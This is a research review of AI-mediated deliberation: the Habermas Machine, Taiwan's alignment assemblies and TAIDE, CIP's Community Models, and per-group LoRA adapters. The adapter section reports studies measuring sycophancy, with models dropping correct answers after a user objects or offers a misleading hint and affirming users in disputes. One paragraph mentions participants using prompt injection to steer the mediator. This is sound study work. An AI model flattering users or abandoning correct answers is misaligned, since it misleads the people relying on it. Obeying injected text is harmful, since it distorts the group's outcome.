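About 77% of the main rounds began with members on both sides of the question. To measure how much the statements reflected each side, the researchers used a language model that converts a text into 768 numbers representing its meaning. Treating these numbers as coordinates, they drew a line from a sentence rejecting the proposal to one supporting it and located every opinion and group statement along that line. They then calculated how much the minority's opinions counted toward the group statement's position.

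On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its weight in the first statements matched that share, at 0.29, and the critiques raised it to 0.36 in the revised statements. If the majority's opinions sat at +1 on the line and the minority's at −1, this would move the statement toward the minority, from 0.42 to 0.28.

People's positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of the proposal, so the line misses a good deal of what they thought. A statement can also move toward the middle through softer wording, without including the minority's reasons.

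Members' own positions, however, moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Dissenters may have found the majority's position easier to accept once the statement had made concessions to them, or they may have given way when they learned they were outnumbered. The researchers partly ruled out repetition as an explanation, because groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move significantly further toward the majority.

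### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online work platform. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and used the machine to discuss nine questions. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage.

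Group agreement increased here too. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions, and it was strongest for the first two in the table.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
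| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings could be due to chance.

Bias in the machine's statements could have produced these shifts, but the researchers found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned toward a proposal and how many members moved toward it. That makes bias a less likely explanation, though a sample this small could miss a weak link. The assembly also had no control group that only answered the two surveys, so some of the movement might have occurred without any discussion, as it did in Meta's forum on chatbots.

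### Fine-tuning and selection

The researchers removed parts of the machine one at a time to see which ones mattered. The simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements, according to the 2026 assessment by Tessler and colleagues. This agrees with the 2022 results, in which unanimity rose only after the researchers added reranking to fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning still matters, because a fine-tuned model predicts the votes used in the election. This small Chinchilla-based reward model predicted them better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model working from a prompt. Tessler and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reward model's training on human preferences for this task. So fine-tuning seems to have been more valuable for predicting who would accept a statement than for writing it. Gemini 1.5 Pro was released in 2024, and a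 current model might well close the gap.

Errors in the predictor can also distort the election without anyone noticing. The simulated votes of people who write in non-standard English, or who struggle to put their views into words, may not reflect what they want. The 2026 assessment suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct any mistakes.

### More candidates and different wording

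If selection does so much of the work, choosing from more candidates should produce better statements. Blair and Larson, whose method builds a statement piece by piece, tested this with questions from the Habermas Machine's public dataset. They prompted a language model with one member's opinion and measured how predictable it then found each word, or word fragment, of the group statement. For a statement of *L* such pieces *a₁* to *a_L*, the score is

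$$\max_i \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_i(a_t)\Big)$$

where π_i(a_t) is the probability of each piece given the text before it and member *i*'s opinion. The part after "max" is called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces. The maximum picks out the member whom the statement fits worst, so lower scores are better.

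The alternative to the machine was best-of-N selection, which generates N statements and keeps the one with the lowest score. In this test, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) wrote all the statements. The researchers scored them with Gemma itself and then with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters).

| Candidates | Machine, scored by Gemma | Best-of-N, scored by Gemma | Machine, scored by Llama | Best-of-N, scored by Llama |
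|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.54 | 18.59 | 12.20 | 11.92 |
| 5 | 17.11 | 9.75 | 12.48 | 7.67 |
| 10 | 17.38 | 9.03 | 11.73 | 7.67 |
| 20 | 19.61 | 6.92 | 13.37 | 7.32 |
| 50 | 15.55 | 7.43 | 12.82 | 7.58 |

More candidates did not clearly help the machine, while best-of-N improved quickly and then levelled off. However, the machine in this comparison was a prompted version that DeepMind had published as code, without the fine-tuned reward model in the version Tessler and colleagues had tested. Best-of-N also had a built-in advantage, because it selected statements by the type of score used to judge them. The Schulze method selects for majority support and was not designed to minimise the worst member's perplexity.

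When GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on behalf of each member, the difference nearly disappeared when both methods had the same number of candidates. The average worst rank was 5.33 for best-of-five and 5.40 for the machine with five candidates. Best-of-50 did much better, at 3.33, but Blair and Larson did not include the machine with 50 candidates in that comparison.

In a separate test on Llama, they also scored statements by the original fine-tuned machine, which had the worst average, 15.69. They note that this may be because a different model, Chinchilla, wrote those statements, and Llama predicts unfamiliar prose less well whatever position it takes. The study gives a reason to test simpler selection methods on real groups, but it does not show that groups would prefer the results, because no people rated any of the statements.

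Participants could also word their opinions to manipulate the model rather than to inform it, a technique known as prompt injection. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies such attacks using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK, including how their success varies with the balance of opinion in the group and the attacker's rhetoric.

The operator's instructions can have a large effect on the statement even when all the participants are sincere. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions in ten online deliberations. Telling a single prompted model to be specific raised its statements' scores for actionability from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5 according to one AI judge, and from 1.4 to 2.9 according to another. The judges disagreed about whether the specific statement represented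 the participants better than the ordinary one. One favoured the specific statement in 26% of decisive comparisons and the other in 87%, which is a good reason not to rely on a single AI judge for such questions.

Low and colleagues also replaced the Schulze method with another way of combining the same rankings. The winning statements scored almost as well for representativeness, with 57% compared to 62% for the Schulze method under one judge, and 88% compared to 93% under the other. The election rule can decide the outcome when preferences look like those in the A-B-C example, but it may matter less in many real groups.

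### Models that write a member's critique

Several of the same DeepMind researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write the critique a particular person would have written. The data came from 2,290 participants in 1,662 rounds with the Habermas Machine. The researchers kept 462 participants and their questions out of training.

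SFT trained the model to produce the critique a person had written, given the question, the person's opinion, the draft statement, and that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. One model of each size was used for everyone, with all the personal information in the prompt. Prompts with a person's earlier writing worked much better than prompts with only demographic details such as age, region and past vote.

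One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The small fine-tuned model wrote that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well". The large one also agreed with the draft but added that the tax should not be so severe that it drives people out. The small model's critique sounds like something a participant might write, but it omits this participant's main concern.

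Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative does not need to copy someone's words, as long as the outcome is equally good for that person. They therefore gave the mediator simulated critiques instead of the real ones and used a reward model to predict how much the people concerned would agree with the revised statement. Predicted agreement fell significantly when the critiques came from models that had not been fine-tuned, even when the researchers replaced only one member's critique. It fell little or not at all when the critiques came from the fine-tuned models.

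The mediator may also hide some of a representative's errors. The researchers had a larger language model compare the revised statements with the ones based on real critiques. When they had replaced only one member's critique, that model rated the statements about equally similar to the originals, whichever model had written the replacement. The researchers think this is probably because the mediator disregards outlying critiques. A poor representative would then be hard to detect from the group's statement alone. A lone dissenter may also have less influence on the revision than the average weight of 0.36 implies, which qualifies the finding about minorities. The researchers acknowledge that the people represented need to validate the method. They intend it for simulating deliberations, not for replacing participants.

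HABERMOLT is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. The agents rely on prompts and a stored profile instead of fine-tuning. Opinions they wrote from the profile alone were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Users can correct what their agent has written, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

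Agents also participate differently from people. In the logic-puzzle discussions that Shao replayed with language models, about a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while the agents almost always posted at least one. A simulated group can therefore participate fully and agree easily even if the real group did neither.

### The case against consensus as the goal

Some political theorists object to the machine's purpose rather than its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) collects several of their arguments. Volpe contends that Habermas did not want deliberation organised to end in consensus, and that optimising for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to communicate on their own terms. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. With Oleart,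 Palomo Hernández also argues that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

The concern applies directly to the machine because it selects statements that members are likely to endorse, and a statement that spells out a conflict of values may win less support than one that leaves it out. Vague wording can also increase support, since each side can read its own view into the text. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tests a measure of ambiguity on a set of texts that includes the machine's statements. If omission and vagueness raise endorsement, a high rating may mean only that the group has avoided the argument it needed to have. Zaghouani proposes that every draft name the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and that members be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them.

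In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's goal is common ground, which they distinguish from shared belief. Common ground consists of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe them. It can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which then sets the agenda for a vote or negotiation. People may also accept a statement because they think the process is fair. The machine's texts are proposals for people to criticise and reject, and the researchers say that AI should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective". They concede that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

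This is a reasonable defence of one way to use the machine, but it does not fully answer the objection to how the researchers trained it. Nothing in the training specifically rewards an accurate account of a disagreement. Such an account is selected only if members rank it above a statement that plays down the disagreement, and the statements in the 2024 experiments typically stated shared values, beginning with words like "We believe". The critique stage is a real safeguard because it lets dissenters object, but the machine also determines how their objections are used.

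Using these statements to train a model that represents the group raises a further problem, because members can accept a statement without believing it. They may have endorsed it as a fair basis for further discussion, but SFT would teach the model to assert it as the group's conviction.

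## Taiwan's alignment assemblies and the Community Models project

In 2023 Taiwan's government planned to fine-tune a language model on the conclusions of public meetings. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) announced in May that it had joined the Alignment Assemblies, public consultations about AI coordinated by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-governmental organisation. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, said that two local assemblies would meet around the end of August to consider how a powerful AI should fit society's norms. The ministry would then use the results to make "a low-rank adaptor to an existing AI" (a LoRA adapter) and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

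Both assemblies met. It is much harder to establish that anyone trained the adapter.

### What the assemblies discussed

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, the official report on the two events in Taipei and Tainan, records 95 participants. Most were volunteers who had contributed to the Ideathon, a government ideas competition, and the rest were invited experts. Tang gives a slightly different account, in which people commented online for a month and the ministry invited those who had made good points. Neither account describes choosing participants by lottery. More than 60% of the participants worked in digital technology or design, about 40% were between 18 and 29, and 61% were men.

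An online vote on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements, helped set the agenda. The 403 voters agreed on many points. For instance, 95% of those who voted on the statement wanted AI-generated content to label its sources. Most took neither side on whether people could trust the government to use AI in its work (36% agreed and 5% disagreed).

Each workshop opened with a short play about generative AI at work and at school. Participants then split among six tables, each with its own topic: the government's own use of AI, regulation, identifying AI-generated information, open data, intellectual property, or education. Every table had facilitators and discussed benefits and risks in the first round and policy tools in the second. The recommendations included regular public hearings, compulsory marks on AI-generated work, and courses in AI literacy.

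These are mostly proposals for ministries and companies, and they give little guidance on how a chatbot should answer a question. A few could be adapted. For example, most groups in one workshop accepted AI as a judge or coach as long as people kept part of the decision, and a developer might turn that into a principle that a chatbot should leave the final choice to the user. But the developer would then be deciding what the participants' view implied for a chatbot, which the groups had not discussed.

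The workshops were more deliberative than an opinion poll but less so than a citizens' assembly. Participants talked for a day with experts present and heard conclusions from other tables. But the ministry's report includes no survey of their opinions before and after, and it acknowledges that they may not have fully understood the topics they were given.

### What the developers trained

Tang's description of the technical plan changed that autumn. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with OpenAI*, a transcript from October 2023, Tang still spoke of communities fine-tuning their own LoRA adapters, but also proposed using an assembly's results to "constitutionally align a local AI". Tang saw the choice between fine-tuning a local model and having one work alongside a larger model as an engineering problem. Soon afterwards, in the ministry's *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*,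 Tang said that the ministry was using transcripts of the workshop videos to align TAIDE constitutionally, following Anthropic's method.

TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, is a national programme to build language models in Traditional Chinese. The National Science and Technology Council launched it in April 2023, basing its work on Meta's open LLaMA models (Taipei Times, 2024). In 2024 Tang said that the workshops had produced a constitutional document for TAIDE's training and that a pilot model was available to download, but did not name the model.

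The obvious candidate for the assemblies' model is TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat, which the developers built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. According to TAIDE's description of the model, they first trained the base on about 41 billion more tokens (words or word fragments) of Traditional Chinese, then fine-tuned it on 128,000 pairs of prompts and responses generated with other Llama 2 models. The pairs cover "Taiwanese values", translation and programming, among other topics, but the developers do not mention an assembly, a constitution or an adapter. TAIDE's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 12 models, and none of the ten most recently updated is named as the assemblies' model.

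In the developers' published tests, TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat averaged 8.26 on 500 writing, summarising and translation tasks, compared with 4.42 for Llama 2 at the same size and 8.68 for GPT-3.5. Those scores measure office skills in two languages. The ministry's report, TAIDE's description and Tang's accounts give no figures on whether the model followed the assemblies, though Tang described plans for a government evaluation centre to check the tuned model against criteria set by the public. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, Tang also cites a comparison in which a "people's AI" did better on fairness, but that result comes from Anthropic's project with CIP and concerns a different model.

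There is testimony that the workshops influenced TAIDE's training, but none of these sources reports a measurement of that influence. According to Tang, people in Taipei and Tainan had "very different expectations" of AI's role in the community. Two adapters, one for each city, could have preserved that difference, but a single constitution for a national model had to merge the two sets of views or choose between them. Tang does not explain how the developers did this.

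### Community Models: from a vote to a chatbot

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wanted to make the same idea available to any group. *Four tools that CIP is working on* describes a plan for a community to write a constitution and fine-tune an open-source model on it. The prototype that followed also starts with a community writing a constitution, but it leaves out the fine-tuning.

*Community Models*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a process in which members of a community propose principles for the AI on a website and vote on one another's proposals through Polis. Software then groups the members by how they voted and keeps only the principles with high support in every group. Suppose 40 members vote alike and another 10 form a second group. A principle supported by 38 people in the first group and 2 in the second has 80% support overall but only 20% in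 the second group, so it fails. CIP calls this group-aware consensus and uses it to stop a majority from writing the whole constitution.

When someone asks the finished chatbot a question, the underlying model analyses the question against the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. Bai and colleagues had used a similar loop of criticism and revision to produce training examples for Constitutional AI, but in Community Models the revised answer goes to the user and the model's weights do not change. The setup instructions in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI (OSCCAI)* include no training step and require a key to Anthropic's paid service, which suggests that the prototype ran on a model whose weights the communities could not have changed.

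This makes a "community model" cheap to create. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* includes one for interfaith groups and one "aligned to Werner Herzog quotes". CIP concentrates on three more serious pilots:

| Community | What its constitution emphasised |
|---|---|
| Sri Lankan journalists covering technology policy | Knowledge of local government, data protection under Sri Lankan law, technical ideas explained through local examples |
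| Nigerian digital influencers | Warnings about ethical red lines, respect for the country's cultural and religious norms, local solutions before outside ones |
| Second Life Project, for people returning from long prison terms | Awareness of trauma after incarceration, awareness of how parole works, legal counsel before any contact with a parole officer |

The best argument for asking communities is that they know about risks outsiders may miss. For example, therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what a client tells them, so the standard advice to talk to someone official may put a former prisoner at risk. The Collective Intelligence Project thinks an outside panel of experts would probably have missed this.

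All three groups finished a constitution and got a working chatbot, but CIP reports that they hardly used it. CIP gives no usage figures. It thinks this happened because people mostly use chatbots alone, for their own tasks, and can get what they want from a commercial model by changing the prompt. It concludes that collective rules make more sense where an individual cannot opt out, such as with a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's triage system. CIP's explanation for the low use is plausible, but the chatbots could equally have been no better than an ordinary assistant. Readers can't tell which is right from CIP's published account, because it doesn't compare the chatbots' answers with those of an ordinary assistant.

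CIP also found that members readily agreed on broad values such as fairness but had trouble describing what those values required of an AI. This may be partly because members vote on a proposal, such as "be respectful", after only reading it. CIP calls these votes "deliberative polls", but the process it describes has neither the briefing nor the moderated discussion of Fishkin's method.

### The argument for local models

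Tang has continued to argue for locally tuned models. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang (2025) objects that a few companies choose the training data, set the objectives and decide what counts as aligned, although the right behaviour depends on the society using the model. Tang compares this with social media in the 2010s, when platforms wrote global moderation rules and Facebook failed to stop military disinformation against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Tang prefers the approach of Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections and the platform shows those that people with differing views rate as helpful.

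The equivalent for language models would be "community-scale assistants", tuned to a community's history, dialect and norms. Tang suggests rewarding them in training for answers that people on opposing sides find reasonable. Under this proposal, companies would also publish their models' rules, and laws would let users take their data elsewhere. Tang has since returned to the subject with Tenzin Yangtso in a project called Reverse Alignment, which an August transcript on archive.tw (2026) introduces as "the other side of alignment".

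Huang (2023) recounts in *Democratizing AI* how a group at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's leading research centre, released a Traditional Chinese model that sometimes gave answers favouring China. The group had built it on an open model trained in Simplified Chinese to save money, and withdrew it after the release. Few communities can afford to train their own base model, so adapting someone else's is the realistic option, but this case shows that a base model's political bias can remain after adaptation.

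In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) make the more theoretical argument that alignment lets already powerful institutions decide which kinds of knowledge a model reproduces, and that training on one group's preferences narrows the range of views a model expresses. They propose aligning models for specific uses, leaving room for conflicting views and giving the people affected a real part in the process. They criticise existing participatory projects for taking participants' input without giving them power over the final model. The Taiwanese workshops seem open to the same criticism, since the ministry's report doesn't describe participants having any say over the tuned model.

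Their second condition also creates a problem for community models. Moving alignment from a company to a community makes the group smaller, but its members still disagree. Dropping every principle that one faction rejects protects that faction from the majority, but it leaves the model without guidance on the questions that divide the community.

Tang's strongest practical evidence concerns legislation. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 447 citizens met online in March 2024 to discuss how to deal with deepfakes and false information. Tang's essay describes them as representative of the population, which the 2023 volunteers were not, and credits them with unanimous parliamentary support for new laws against scam advertisements. Tang says that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within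 a year. TAIDE served as a mediator, combining the proposals from 44 discussion rooms into one package. The success supports deliberation as a way of making law, but it has little bearing on whether fine-tuning can make a model follow an assembly.

### Data, upkeep and undetected failure

An assembly produces very little training data. If each of the 95 participants in Taiwan had written ten example answers, the 950 examples would have made up about 0.7% of TAIDE's fine-tuning set. Training a separate adapter on them would prevent the rest of the set from outweighing them, but with so few examples the adapter might learn the style of the answers and miss the reasons behind them. Developers can use a model to generate thousands more examples from a constitution, but that model's interpretation of each principle then determines whatever the constitution leaves unspecified. Tang told OpenAI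 that summaries destroy the nuance of a discussion, and hoped to capture more of it from recordings, but the ministry still relied on people to read and summarise the workshop material.

Somebody also has to maintain the adapter. It works only with the base model it was trained on, and base models change quickly. TAIDE moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3 in April 2024 and had a version built on Google's Gemma 3 by August 2025. At each change, a community would need its old training data, someone able to retrain the adapter, and money to pay for it. In Taiwan, one ministry ran the workshops, a separate council built the model, and Tang, who connected the two, is no longer digital minister. CIP's approach has the advantage that a written constitution is easier to carry over to a new model, but a community that relies on a company's service can't control when the underlying model changes.

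An adapter that had learned nothing from an assembly would be hard to detect, because it would still write fluent Chinese and score well on TAIDE's benchmark. Tang says that communities can tune a model and "see for themselves" whether it responds better, but people who spent a day writing the rules may well see an improvement that is not there. They would have to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and even then chance could mislead a small group. If 20 members each judged one pair of answers and the adapter had made no difference, 14 or more would still prefer the adapted model about 6% of the time. The comparison should also include the original model with the constitution in its prompt, because an adapter that does no better than a page of instructions is not worth maintaining.

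The AI Objectives Institute built a tool for chatting with clusters of opinion from such consultations. Deger Turan of the institute told Tang's team that the AI would "probably not" represent a community accurately, but valued it for finding points of disagreement that people could then discuss.

Specific rules are the easiest to check. For example, the Second Life Project could write fifty questions that people on parole might ask and count how often the chatbot recommends a lawyer first. CIP now advises communities to start with cases like these, where existing models give bad answers. "Respect cultural norms" can't be checked this way until the Nigerian influencers agree on examples of respectful and disrespectful answers, which would require the discussion that the voting process left out.

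## One small adapter for each group

The Taiwanese project did not establish whether an adapter trained for a group actually brings a model closer to that group's views. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested this with 13 categories of American survey respondents, such as Democrats or people with low incomes. They trained separate LoRA adapters for each group, measured how much closer the models came to the group's opinions, and checked whether the training also changed the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks. The respondents never discussed the questions with one another, so the adapters learned opinions that had not been shaped by group deliberation.

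### From survey answers to adapters

The opinions came from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew Research Center surveys that records each person's answers and background. Zhao and colleagues divided the respondents by party, gender, education, income and marital status. They counted people who leaned toward a party as its supporters and left out those who didn't lean toward any party.

Survey questions do not look like conversations with a chatbot, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each one as a message from a user. The same model wrote short replies, each arguing for one of the survey's answer options without hedging. The researchers held out 265 of the remaining 1,330 questions for testing.

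In each preference pair, the preferred reply argues for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argues for a different one. The researchers dropped a question from the party training if Democrats and Republicans had the same most common answer, since it could not teach an adapter how the two differ. They did the same for the other divisions. Each remaining question gave every group 30 pairs, for a total of 28,170 for each party and 13,500 for each gender.

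The researchers used four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3. For every combination of model and group, they trained one adapter by SFT on the preferred replies alone and another by DPO on the full pairs. This produced 104 adapters, all of rank 16. Training each adapter took one pass through its data and less than three hours on a single GPU.

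### How much closer the models came

For each held-out question, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the replies for each option and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. The table gives the share of questions on which this answer matched the group's most common answer, averaged over the four models.

| Group | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
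|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 39.1% | 41.7% |
| Women | 39.0% | 47.7% | 48.2% |
| Men | 40.8% | 41.6% | 43.6% |
| High school or less | 39.1% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| Some college | 41.2% | 44.1% | 48.4% |
| College degree or above | 40.1% | 46.1% | 47.8% |
| Low income | 40.5% | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| Middle income | 40.6% | 44.6% | 47.4% |
| High income | 39.8% | 44.7% | 46.2% |
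| Married or partnered | 40.0% | 44.3% | 44.9% |
| Previously married | 40.0% | 45.1% | 46.4% |
| Never married | 40.3% | 45.1% | 49.1% |

On average, SFT raised the match from about 40% to 45%, and DPO raised it to 47%. DPO produced the larger gain in 83% of the 52 combinations of model and group. Even after DPO, only the Democratic adapters chose their group's favourite answer more than half the time.

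The same amount of training also helped some groups more than others. With DPO, Democrats gained 12.9 points and Republicans 6.8, so the gap between them roughly doubled. Women gained 9.2 points and men 2.8. Both differences appeared in all four models, whereas the differences by education and income could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chat models already lean left, which would make it harder to train them toward Republican answers, but did not test this.

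An adapter could also raise its score by favouring answers popular with everybody. To check for this, the researchers used questions on which two groups had different favourites. Before training, the models chose a given group's favourite 29.1% of the time. After DPO, the group's own adapter chose it 40.6% of the time and other groups' adapters 28.0%. After SFT, the figures were 37.7% and 30.3%, so a small part of SFT's gain was not specific to the group. The gap between a group's own adapter and the others also varied with how people were divided. With DPO, it was 27 points for the two parties but only 7 for marital status.

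A one-line prompt naming the group raised the average match by only about one point. This is a poor test of prompting because the line described the user as a member of the group rather than instructing the model to answer as the group would.

### Side effects on unrelated tasks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suspected that training a model on what a particular audience likes to hear would encourage it. They tested the adapters on three kinds of task, none of which named a group:

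- The models answered 1,002 factual questions with and without a hint from the user. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell when the user doubted the right answer or suggested a wrong one.
- The models answered another 1,000 questions, and after each answer the user objected: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- The models responded to Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, in cases where other Reddit users had decided that they had. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for how much they affirmed the author, how indirectly they expressed a judgment, and how fully they accepted the author's account.

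The table averages the scores over the four base models. All the adapters for one base model start from the same weights, so any difference between two adapters' scores is also the difference in how much training changed those scores.

| Measure | SFT, all groups | DPO, all groups | SFT, Democrats / Republicans | DPO, Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints (points) | 7.6 | 5.1 | 11.2 / 6.5 | 4.3 / 5.7 |
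| Questions on which a right answer became wrong after the objection | 13.7% | 12.2% | 13.2% / 13.0% | 10.1% / 13.1% |
| Affirming the author (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.80 | 2.62 / 2.44 | 2.93 / 2.66 |
| Indirectness (1–5) | 1.93 | 3.33 | 1.91 / 1.93 | 3.23 / 3.32 |
| Accepting the author's account (1–5) | 4.64 | 4.41 | 4.70 / 4.52 | 4.39 / 4.41 |

The largest effect was on style. SFT made the models blunter in all 52 cases, by more than a point on the indirectness scale, while DPO left them close to where they started. The training data probably explain much of this, because every reply in them argues for one view without hedging. SFT teaches a model whatever the preferred replies have in common, including their bluntness. In DPO the rejected reply is just as blunt, so bluntness does not distinguish it from the preferred one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO may also change style less because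 it ties the model to a frozen copy of itself. If the training data are responsible, a person who writes SFT answers for an assembly will teach the model their own style along with the assembly's position.

Unlike bluntness, giving up correct answers is a fault in itself. Misleading hints reduced accuracy more for the SFT models than for the DPO models on average, though not for Llama. The SFT results also varied widely between groups. On the larger Qwen model, the adapter for people who had never married lost 17.4 points, while the adapter for people with a high-school education or less gained about 4 points.

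Such contrasts may partly reflect chance, because the researchers trained each adapter only once, with a single random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. A second run might put the groups in a different order. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The best available check is whether a result recurs in all four base models, which other developers had trained independently.

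Adapters trained with DPO differed by party in two ways. Republican adapters affirmed Reddit posters less than the original models did for all four models, and Democratic adapters affirmed them more for three. Democratic adapters also abandoned fewer correct answers after an objection than Republican ones did, for all four models. With SFT, the difference in abandoned answers almost disappeared. The side effects therefore depend on the training method as well as the group, and a developer can't predict them from the group's opinions alone.

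These shifts are also easy to miss in a summary score. An adapter may become more affirming but less likely to accept the author's account, and the two changes partly cancel. Across all conditions, the average shift was about twice as large when direction was ignored as when opposite shifts were allowed to cancel. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each measure separately for each group.

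Some of the movement may not be sycophancy. In one Reddit post, a man had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The Democratic adapter's reply was that he was not the bad guy and that his employer might have staffing problems, while the Republican adapter's reply pointed to workplace policies. The most similar question in the training data was whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family, and the most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans.

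The adapters may have applied a view about work and family to a stranger's dispute, which would be a transfer of opinion rather than flattery. But the similarity between the post and the survey question was low, around 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the connection is only a guess. There is also a problem with the data, because the survey asked what people had done and the training turned their answer into a position for the model to defend.

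### Unseen questions, groups and languages

Zhao and colleagues' held-out questions came from the same surveys as their training questions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used a harder test. They trained models on the 3,229 Pew survey questions in SubPOP, a dataset they built. They then tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys, which covered new topics, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. For each base model, they trained a single LoRA adapter for 22 groups, rather than one per group, and used the prompt to name the group whose answers the model should predict.

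Suh and colleagues also trained on the full spread of a group's answers. This avoids a serious loss in Zhao and colleagues' method. If 40% of a group choose A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C, their adapter learns to argue for A and to treat B as a mistake. Suh and colleagues instead made the following quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as small as possible:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta)=\sum_a p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

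Here *p_H(a)* is the share of the group that chose answer *a*, and *p_θ(a)* is the probability the model gives to that answer. Suppose 60% of a group agree with a proposal and 40% disagree. A model that predicts 60% and 40% has a loss of zero. The loss is 0.31 if it predicts 90% and 10%, and 1.18 if it predicts 99% and 1%. The loss grows as the prediction for the minority falls further below its actual share, so training discourages the model from ignoring the minority.

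The researchers scored the predictions by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the prediction into the group's real answers. A lower distance means a better prediction. The table gives results for the smallest and largest of the four models.

| Prediction | New Pew topics, Llama 2 (7B) | New Pew topics, Llama 3 (70B) | General Social Survey, Llama 2 (7B) | General Social Survey, Llama 3 (70B) |
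|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| A fresh sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

With prompting alone, the smaller model did little better than a uniform guess. Fine-tuning reduced the distance from the real answers by 32% to 41% in these four comparisons, but the predictions were still about three times as far away as a fresh sample of respondents would be. This improvement is good evidence that the training carried over to new topics and to another institution's survey.

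The training also carried over to new groups. The training data had no age groups, yet for people in four age bands the smaller Llama model closed 44.7% of the gap between prompting and a fresh human sample, compared with 46.7% for the groups it was trained on. The data also included only two levels of education, but the model's predictions for six levels differed from one another much as the real answers did, with neighbouring levels closest together.

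This is useful for Suh and colleagues' purpose, which is to help researchers try out a survey before they run it. It is less comfortable as a form of representation, because the model can answer for people under 30 without having been fine-tuned on their answers. It must be extrapolating from other groups and from the large amount of text about young people in its pretraining data. It probably could not do the same for an assembly, because that data contains nothing about what sixty particular residents will conclude next month.

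An assembly would also struggle to supply enough data. A quarter of the SubPOP training set gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement, but even that quarter is equivalent to about 800 questions with answers from 22 groups. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models would need 25 times the full dataset to reduce the distance to 0.07.

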